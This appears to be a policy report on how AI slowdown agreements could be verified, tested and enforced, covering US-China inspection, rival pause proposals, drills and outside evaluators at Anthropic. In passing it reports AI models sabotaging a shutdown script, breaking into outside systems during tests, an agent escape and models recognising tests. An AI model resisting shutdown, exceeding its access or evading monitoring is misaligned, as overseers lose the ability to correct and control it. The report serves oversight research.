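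Someone who reports a secret military project risks prison or worse, particularly in China. Protection has to come from outside the country, because a cheating government would be in charge of enforcing any law against punishing informants. Informants need a reporting channel that the government can't monitor and an offer to resettle their families abroad. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists outside the country and to help relatives travel with them. Regular interviews with everyone also give some protection, because a government can't tell which of, say, 500 conversations produced the tip. Tips can be false, so they should lead to an inspection rather than straight to sanctions.

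### Which methods are ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues outline workable ways to check compliance with several kinds of AI agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), but judge that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND review from the same year by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification, which use features inside chips, devices attached to them, and people. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against determined attackers.

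| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Yes | Miss small or disguised sites |
| Counting new chips at the factory | Mostly | Needs access to Chinese factories |
| Finding chips already sold | Partly | Smuggling and poor records |
| Inspectors who count chips on site | Yes | The host has to admit them |
| Interviews and informants | Yes | Reprisals |
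| Devices that monitor network traffic | Need development | Tampering, and fear of spying |
| Repeating samples of the work | Needs development | Covers only declared chips |
| Monitoring features inside chips | Need development | Older chips lack them |

A full halt would be easier to check today than a partial slowdown. Inspectors can already confirm that a data centre has no power, but confirming that it is only serving customers needs equipment that is not ready. Lifland and colleagues warn that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while. The countries would lose the revenue that makes a slowdown bearable.

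### When cheating pays

No set of methods would catch every violation immediately, so a slowdown agreement depends on each side being able to detect and respond to a violation before the state that cheats gains a significant advantage.

Suppose two countries have halted and the one behind starts a secret project. It catches up only if it stays hidden for long enough:

time it must stay hidden = lead ÷ speed of the secret project − time the rival needs to restart

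The lead is measured in months of progress at the normal pace, so a project at half speed makes half a month of progress each month. The percentages are the cheat's chance of staying hidden for the required time, if the rival needs two months to restart after discovering the cheating and inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of discovering it in any month.

| Speed of the secret project | Rival 3 months ahead | Rival 9 months ahead |
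|---|---|---|
| Half the normal pace | 4 months (52%) | 16 months (7%) |
| Normal pace | 1 month (85%) | 7 months (32%) |
| Twice the normal pace | No time (100%) | 2.5 months (67%) |

This example assumes that a state that cheats gains 10 if it catches up and loses 5, through sanctions and damaged trust, if it is discovered first. Cheating then has a positive expected value whenever the chance of success is above one third. The chance is that high in every case when the rival's lead is three months, but with a nine-month lead, it is that high only if the secret project runs at twice the normal pace.

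Better inspection can make up for a short lead. With a lead of three months and a secret project running at half speed, raising the monthly chance of discovery from 15 to 25 per cent cuts the cheater's chance of success from 52 to 32 per cent, which is low enough that cheating is no longer worthwhile. Shortening the other state's restart time from two months to one helps less, cutting the chance from 52 to 44 per cent.

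The figures are invented, and they leave out that a faster project needs more chips and is easier to find. But the direction of the results is fairly robust. AI that automates research makes the bottom row more likely, so detection has to get faster as models improve. If the two countries draw level during the agreement, both lose their margin of safety.

The leader can cheat too, and its lead does not protect the follower. If a country nine months ahead secretly keeps working at half speed, and its halted rival takes six months to notice and two more to restart, the lead grows to 13 months. China therefore needs good inspection more than the United States does, although the United States has more secrets that inspectors could find.

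### Where the proposals differ

Proposals for slowing AI development in the United States and China disagree about what should stop and how to respond if one country cheats. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would stop all progress towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario built around "Plan A", in which both countries let progress continue slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues for a temporary pause by leading laboratories in several countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats of sabotage, which need no agreement.

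| Proposal | What stops | Who checks | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, each for itself | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Plan A | Rapid progress driven by automated research | Both governments, helped by published research | Its rival can destroy much of its computing power |
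| Anthropic's pause | Frontier development at the leading laboratories | The laboratories, by means still to be developed | Unspecified |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any bid for AI dominance | Intelligence agencies | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks |

### MIRI's agreement

Under the MIRI proposal, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models.

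The limit on unmonitored chips fits these numbers well. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. After two years, those 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 80 days. After three years, a single H100 could do more than 16 can today, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Such progress is their main reason for proposing to ban research as well as training.

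The research ban is the most disturbing part of the proposal, because governments would have to watch what scientists work on. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers, but reply that a private company with a superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Their reply is reasonable if superintelligence is close and as dangerous as they believe. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 1 per cent would probably think these powers unjustified.

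An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. They would need to bring in other countries, because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. If a country refused to join or cheated, members would start with export controls and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI project. The restrictions would last until researchers had been successfully solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods worked, which might take decades.

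The agreement would be weaker against a member that openly quit, because it leaves the chips in place and a large country could restart training quickly. If the members dismantled their chips and factories, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and admit that they may have struck the wrong balance. They concede that the political will for any version of the agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

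### Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

Plan A handles research in the opposite way to the MIRI agreement. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods and results, while those serving customers could keep their work private. Publication makes violations easier to notice and lets outsiders study the dangers. It should also weaken the race, as full openness did in Gan's model. But anyone with hidden chips can read the published methods too, so a secret cluster becomes more capable every year. Plan A therefore depends even more than the MIRI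 agreement on finding hidden chips.

If the deal collapsed, both sides could use the chips they had built up during the slowdown to speed up AI development. Lifland and colleagues propose "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal, for example with kill switches. Neither side would then gain by quitting. But a hacker could also trigger a kill switch, as could a government that mistook a fault for an attack. Few defence ministries would run important systems on chips that an adversary could destroy.

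In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that checking compliance doesn't settle who gets what. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would reject it for that reason. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The worked example supports this objection, because the lead that reassures one side leaves the other exposed. The obstacle is serious but not always impossible to overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while each feared the other's advantages, usually after both had concluded they could not win the race outright.

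### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's proposal is the least detailed of the four but comes from a company that would have to carry it out. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. If such a way existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause, provided the other leading developers verifiably did too.

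"Expects" is weaker than a promise, and the condition lets any laboratory near the frontier block a pause. Anthropic admits that the means don't exist, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It also doesn't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

Chinese academics were sceptical of Anthropic's call for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company filed for a share listing three days before the call and released two new models five days after it. Fortune also doubted that companies preparing to sell shares would agree to stop. The Fudan analysis also raises practical problems. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to be welcome on the classified military networks where eight American firms agreed in May to run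 AI. Models also change within months or weeks, so the technology covered by an agreement could be out of date before negotiators finish writing it.

Fudan's objection that thousands of start-ups and universities could ignore a pause is weaker, because few of them could assemble 13,000 chips unnoticed. They would become important only after years of the efficiency gains that worry Scher and colleagues, which is a reason not to rely on a pause for very long.

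Companies also can't make this agreement alone, because only governments can admit foreign inspectors to military sites or stop a secret state project. Anthropic's proposal is best understood as an offer to take part if governments build the system.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can restrain one another without a formal agreement. A state that fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI can sabotage the rival's project. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state knows this, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the position of the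 leading AI powers.

The idea needs little trust, which helps when neither government wants inspectors. To make it more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, and that they build data centres far from cities.

Critics of deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects doubt that the threat would work in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states can't reliably see how close a rival is, so they might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips or attack a project that posed no threat. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that it is unclear when a state should attack, and that the state can't be sure sabotage would succeed. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable and everyone knows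 what retaliation would do, whereas an AI project whose data centre is destroyed may resume in another building within months, using copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

Supporters of sabotage can reply that it only needs to delay a project, and that a state can repeat it. This is plausible for quiet cyberattacks but much less so for bombing a nuclear-armed country, which could start a war. Threats of sabotage also make inspection harder, because a state that declares its data centres shows its rivals where to attack. Still, all these proposals rely on some threat, since even under MIRI's agreement a cheat's project would ultimately be disrupted. An agreement can at least define cheating in advance and give the accused a chance to answer.

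### Where the governments stand

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September, China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight results. The two sides agreed to continue a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts, which are almost the same, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither text mentions slowing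 down or inspection.

Trump rejected anything more the day after the visit. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He was candidly stating the leading state's objection to inspection. That objection holds only while the United States stays ahead, and only if the danger comes from China rather than from the technology.

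Work on the incident channel continued after this rejection. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes reported that in speeches at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

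Chinese officials sound more willing to cooperate. A few days after the Washington visit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But these statements commit China only to talking, and Xinhua's list contains no offer to limit training or admit inspectors. Asia Times reports that before the summit, Chinese state media and analysts argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and expected the US to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. A planner can't tell from this whether China would accept a verified slowdown, because nobody has publicly offered it one.

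On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN can give smaller countries a voice and might eventually supply inspectors, but it can't make either of the two leading AI powers accept them.

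### Steps that need no treaty

Besides reporting accidents, governments could use the incident channel to ask about a new data centre that looks like a secret project before assuming the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. The channel needs technical staff on both sides who can judge an answer, and a rule about which incidents to report. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July would be a good test case for drafting that rule.

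The two governments could also test inspection methods on unimportant hardware. Each might let the other's specialists install monitoring devices on one ageing cluster, and the host would then try to evade the monitoring. Both would learn which methods work while revealing almost nothing, and neither would have to slow down.

A developer can prepare on its own by recording the serial number and location of every chip it buys and storing a daily fingerprint of its training logs with an outside party. It can also design new data centres so that inspectors could later restrict traffic between groups of chips. These measures cost little during construction. The records would also be more convincing than any the company put together after an agreement, when it might have a reason to leave something out.

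## Testing a plan before it is needed

A plan for slowing down requires people to do things they have rarely done. Someone has to reach the head of security on a Sunday, engineers have to stop thousands of chips without ruining a training run, and directors have to agree on what a contract allows. A project can test in advance how well they would do these things.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
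|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise: leaders talk through an invented crisis | Disputes about who decides, missing contract terms, evidence nobody collects | Whether leaders would accept a real loss |
| Command drill: a practice order goes out without warning | Who is unreachable, how long the order takes to arrive, whether staff check that it is genuine | Whether staff would obey an order they thought was wrong |
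| Short real halt: one training run stops for a few days | Technical faults, idle chips, work that carries on elsewhere | How customers, investors and rivals would react to a long halt |

In version 2 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to run exercises to prepare for emergencies, including a pause in training. The current version has no such promise.

### Running the tests

The players in a tabletop exercise should be the people who would make the real decisions. A facilitator might tell them that it is Friday afternoon and that outside evaluators can no longer rule out a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Then a rival releases a better model, and a defence official phones to ask whether the military's copies are safe. The players should have to write the halt order and find the contract clause they are relying on, because otherwise they may only agree that safety matters.

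An exercise can reveal a problem that nobody then fixes. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. Officials found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that states struggled to get equipment. Both problems remained when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. Each finding therefore needs a deadline and someone responsible for fixing it, and the next exercise should test the fix.

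Technology companies already drill for other disasters. Google's staff have been disabling their own systems as a test since 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes a test in which staff couldn't work out how to approve emergency spending on generator fuel. An attempt to halt an AI project could fail because of an equally small problem.

A frontier developer should hold some drills at night, with the chief executive out of reach. It should occasionally send a false order to test whether staff would catch a hacker who tried to stop a run by impersonating whoever is in charge. The drills should also cover AI agents, which now do much of the work. In 2025, the safety group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown script. Models have changed a lot since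 then, so a developer needs to test the ones it uses now. A simple way to judge a shutdown drill is to measure how much computing is still running an hour after the order.

A company can afford to test its plan with a real halt if the halt is small. Anthropic's computing costs about $1.34 billion a week, by the earlier estimate. If one training run uses a tenth of that, stopping it for three days wastes about $57 million, which equals seven to eight hours of the company's sales. Engineers would learn whether the run resumes cleanly from its last saved copy and whether the chips can switch to serving customers. They would also see whether researchers quietly move their experiments to another cluster.

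Anthropic carried out an unplanned halt of roughly this kind in July. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet during them. Anthropic doesn't sell evaluations, so this quick halt is weak evidence of how fast it would stop work that rivals could overtake.

### What players do in games about AI races

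Researchers have also used strategy games to study how governments and companies might behave in an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, teams play states and AI companies, and decide each turn what to develop and how far to cooperate. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 of these games, played over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races often destabilised the games. Players reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them, and weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

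The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises before it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In these exercises, one player represents the AI systems, and the others can't be sure what goals those systems have. In the scenario, a committee learns that its most advanced AI is probably working against it and must choose whether to slow down. The scenario has one ending for each choice, so it doesn't show which choice players make more often.

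In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. In one exercise, they faced a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a state, criminals or an uncontrolled AI was responsible. Their response depended heavily on which it was. If real officials behaved the same way, a halt would be easier to agree on if a company could quickly show them what its model had done.

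None of this gives a planner a reliable estimate of how often people slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe patterns that facilitators noticed rather than a count. Even with a count, if players halted in 7 games out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

Running more games would not remove the deeper problems. Many players already worry about AI and may slow down more readily than a chief executive would. Others may race because it is more fun and the game has no real consequences. The facilitator also decides what a halt achieves. If the facilitator rules that China catches up six months after an American pause, that outcome reflects the facilitator's beliefs about China.

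Games are good at exposing a bad plan, especially when the people responsible for it take part. In 1983 the US defence secretary and the country's top general joined a war game called Proud Prophet, which used real war plans. In the game, limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade the Soviet side to stop fighting led to all-out nuclear war. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, American leaders afterwards lost interest in several of the ideas it had tested. A frontier AI developer could run a similar game using its actual safety framework, contracts and cash forecasts.

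### Whether one slowdown makes the next one easier

Some supporters of an early slowdown value the practice it provides as much as the extra time. A company that has stopped once has already written the order to stop and learned which systems are hard to stop. Enforcing one slowdown also gives a government the beginnings of an inspection system. An early slowdown might also change minds, since many people who would welcome one assume it is impossible.

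Critics reply that a slowdown will look like a false alarm if no disaster follows. Covid-19 offers some evidence for both sides. Many people accepted the first lockdowns but resented later ones, so a government might now find it harder to impose another. But governments and companies learned to develop and distribute vaccines much faster, and have kept much of that knowledge.

A slowdown can also create an organisation that never wants to end it. Opponents of a pause often cite nuclear power, where they think regulators had every reason to prevent accidents and little reason to allow new plants. This is a fair objection to a new agency with no conditions for ending the slowdown, but it hardly applies to a company that stops one training run for three days.

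Stopping research is much harder than switching off access to a finished model. Only the second was needed in June, when the US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours without a rehearsal, but some people cite that case as a reason to doubt that rehearsals are needed.

The Covid-19 example suggests that technical skill carries over from one emergency to the next better than public support does. If so, a small halt that customers barely notice offers most of the benefit with little risk of a backlash. A long national halt based on weak evidence is much riskier.

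The events of 2026 are consistent with slowdowns getting easier with practice. Anthropic stopped some training in the summer after two incidents, then postponed a training run in November without an incident prompting it. But Amodei publicly supported pacing between the two decisions, so the company might have postponed the run even without the earlier practice.

### Evaluators inside the company

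Outsiders also need a way to confirm that a halt is real. In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

To verify a halt, evaluators need access to the company's training calendar, computing records, unreleased models, and original logs rather than summaries. They also need to be able to speak privately with staff and publish what they find, or the public will have to trust the company's own account.

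Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company is also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests can mislead and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

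Preparing records for outside evaluators can reveal problems before the evaluators read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

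### How evaluators compare with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records. Their agencies can also fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR also doesn't meet the standards of independence that apply to financial auditors. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

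Gyges is right about authority and staffing. In 2012, about 65 examiners from a single agency were working at JPMorgan Chase, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. They still did not catch the trades that cost the bank roughly $6 billion until newspapers wrote about them. Legal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

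The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to settle. Social ties could well soften its judgements, but it has published findings that embarrass Anthropic. A contract could fix some of the other weaknesses. Anthropic could guarantee access for two years, let METR announce if that access ends early, and agree to slow down if METR judges that it should.

### What METR's reviews found

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based on the older and more limited kind of access. It relied entirely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

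Jurkovic and colleagues judged that Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

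Reassurance based on a model's limits no longer applies once a better model is released. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 just 20 days after the review came out. A slowdown plan should therefore require a new review for each substantially more capable model before staff start using it for research.

Outsiders also can't learn from a company's report what the company itself has missed. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about the fourth break-in until staff went back to the transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An outsider who sees only the test results can't correct for that.

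METR had far more access for its November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. The evaluators learned more, but the public saw less of what had persuaded them because of Anthropic's redactions. METR did keep the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and every such agreement should include that right.

### A checklist, and signs that a plan is failing

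Someone judging a published plan can ask seven questions:

1. Trigger: could an outsider tell when it has fired, and does a specific action follow?
2. Authority: who can stop the work tonight, and who could reverse the decision tomorrow?
3. Money: can the project pay its bills through the longest halt it plans?
4. Government: what happens to military users, and which officials will hear the reason?
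5. Rivals: what will the project do if a close competitor keeps going?
6. Verification: who outside the project can confirm that the work has stopped?
7. Exit: what must be true before work resumes, and who decides?

A plan's owners can also gradually weaken it while it still appears sound. The clearest warning sign is a threshold that changes as models approach it. The change history in Anthropic's policy shows that several requirements were loosened. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own once triggered stricter safeguards, but after a revision in October 2024 it only triggered more testing. The same revision allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

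Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. For example, it decided that frequent deadlines were leading its teams to rush their tests instead of improving them. Not every change loosened the policy, since Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. An outsider usually can't tell from one revision whether a company has learned something or given in to pressure. Applying any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change would be a useful safeguard, because a company couldn't then loosen a threshold to rescue a model that is about to fail. Anthropic makes its revisions easier to check by publishing marked-up comparisons of its policy's versions.

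It is also a bad sign if evaluators lose access, or if the restart date stays fixed while the safety work falls behind. If every drill succeeds, the drills are probably too easy.

### The checklist applied to Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test case because it has published more about its plans than most developers have. These marks are based on its public documents up to early December 2026.

| Item | Mark | Reason |
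|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly met | Anthropic defined a threshold for automated AI research and declared it met, but crossing it doesn't start a slowdown |
| Authority | Partly met | The chief executive can stop work at once, and the board can overrule him, but the policy no longer promises drills |
| Money | Met | Reserves of about $200 billion are roughly seven times the estimated cost of a six-month halt, though none of the money is set aside for one |
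| Government | Not shown | No public plan covers military users or a channel for explaining a halt to officials |
| Rivals | Partly met | Promises to delay apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close rivals are careful, but not in a close race with a careless one |
| Verification | Partly met | METR can publish without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions and withdraw access |
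| Exit | Partly met | November's delay has a minimum length and Anthropic can extend it, but there is no public standard for resuming |

Anthropic could probably halt for several months if Amodei wanted to, but very little in these documents would make the company stop if he didn't. Its policy usually leaves the final judgement on each Risk Report, and on any plans that depend on that report, to the chief executive and a designated member of staff.

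Anthropic may have better plans that it hasn't published, particularly for dealing with officials. METR could confirm that such plans exist without revealing them. Anthropic could also bring back its promise to run drills and publish how long the latest one took, from the first alarm until the last chip stopped.
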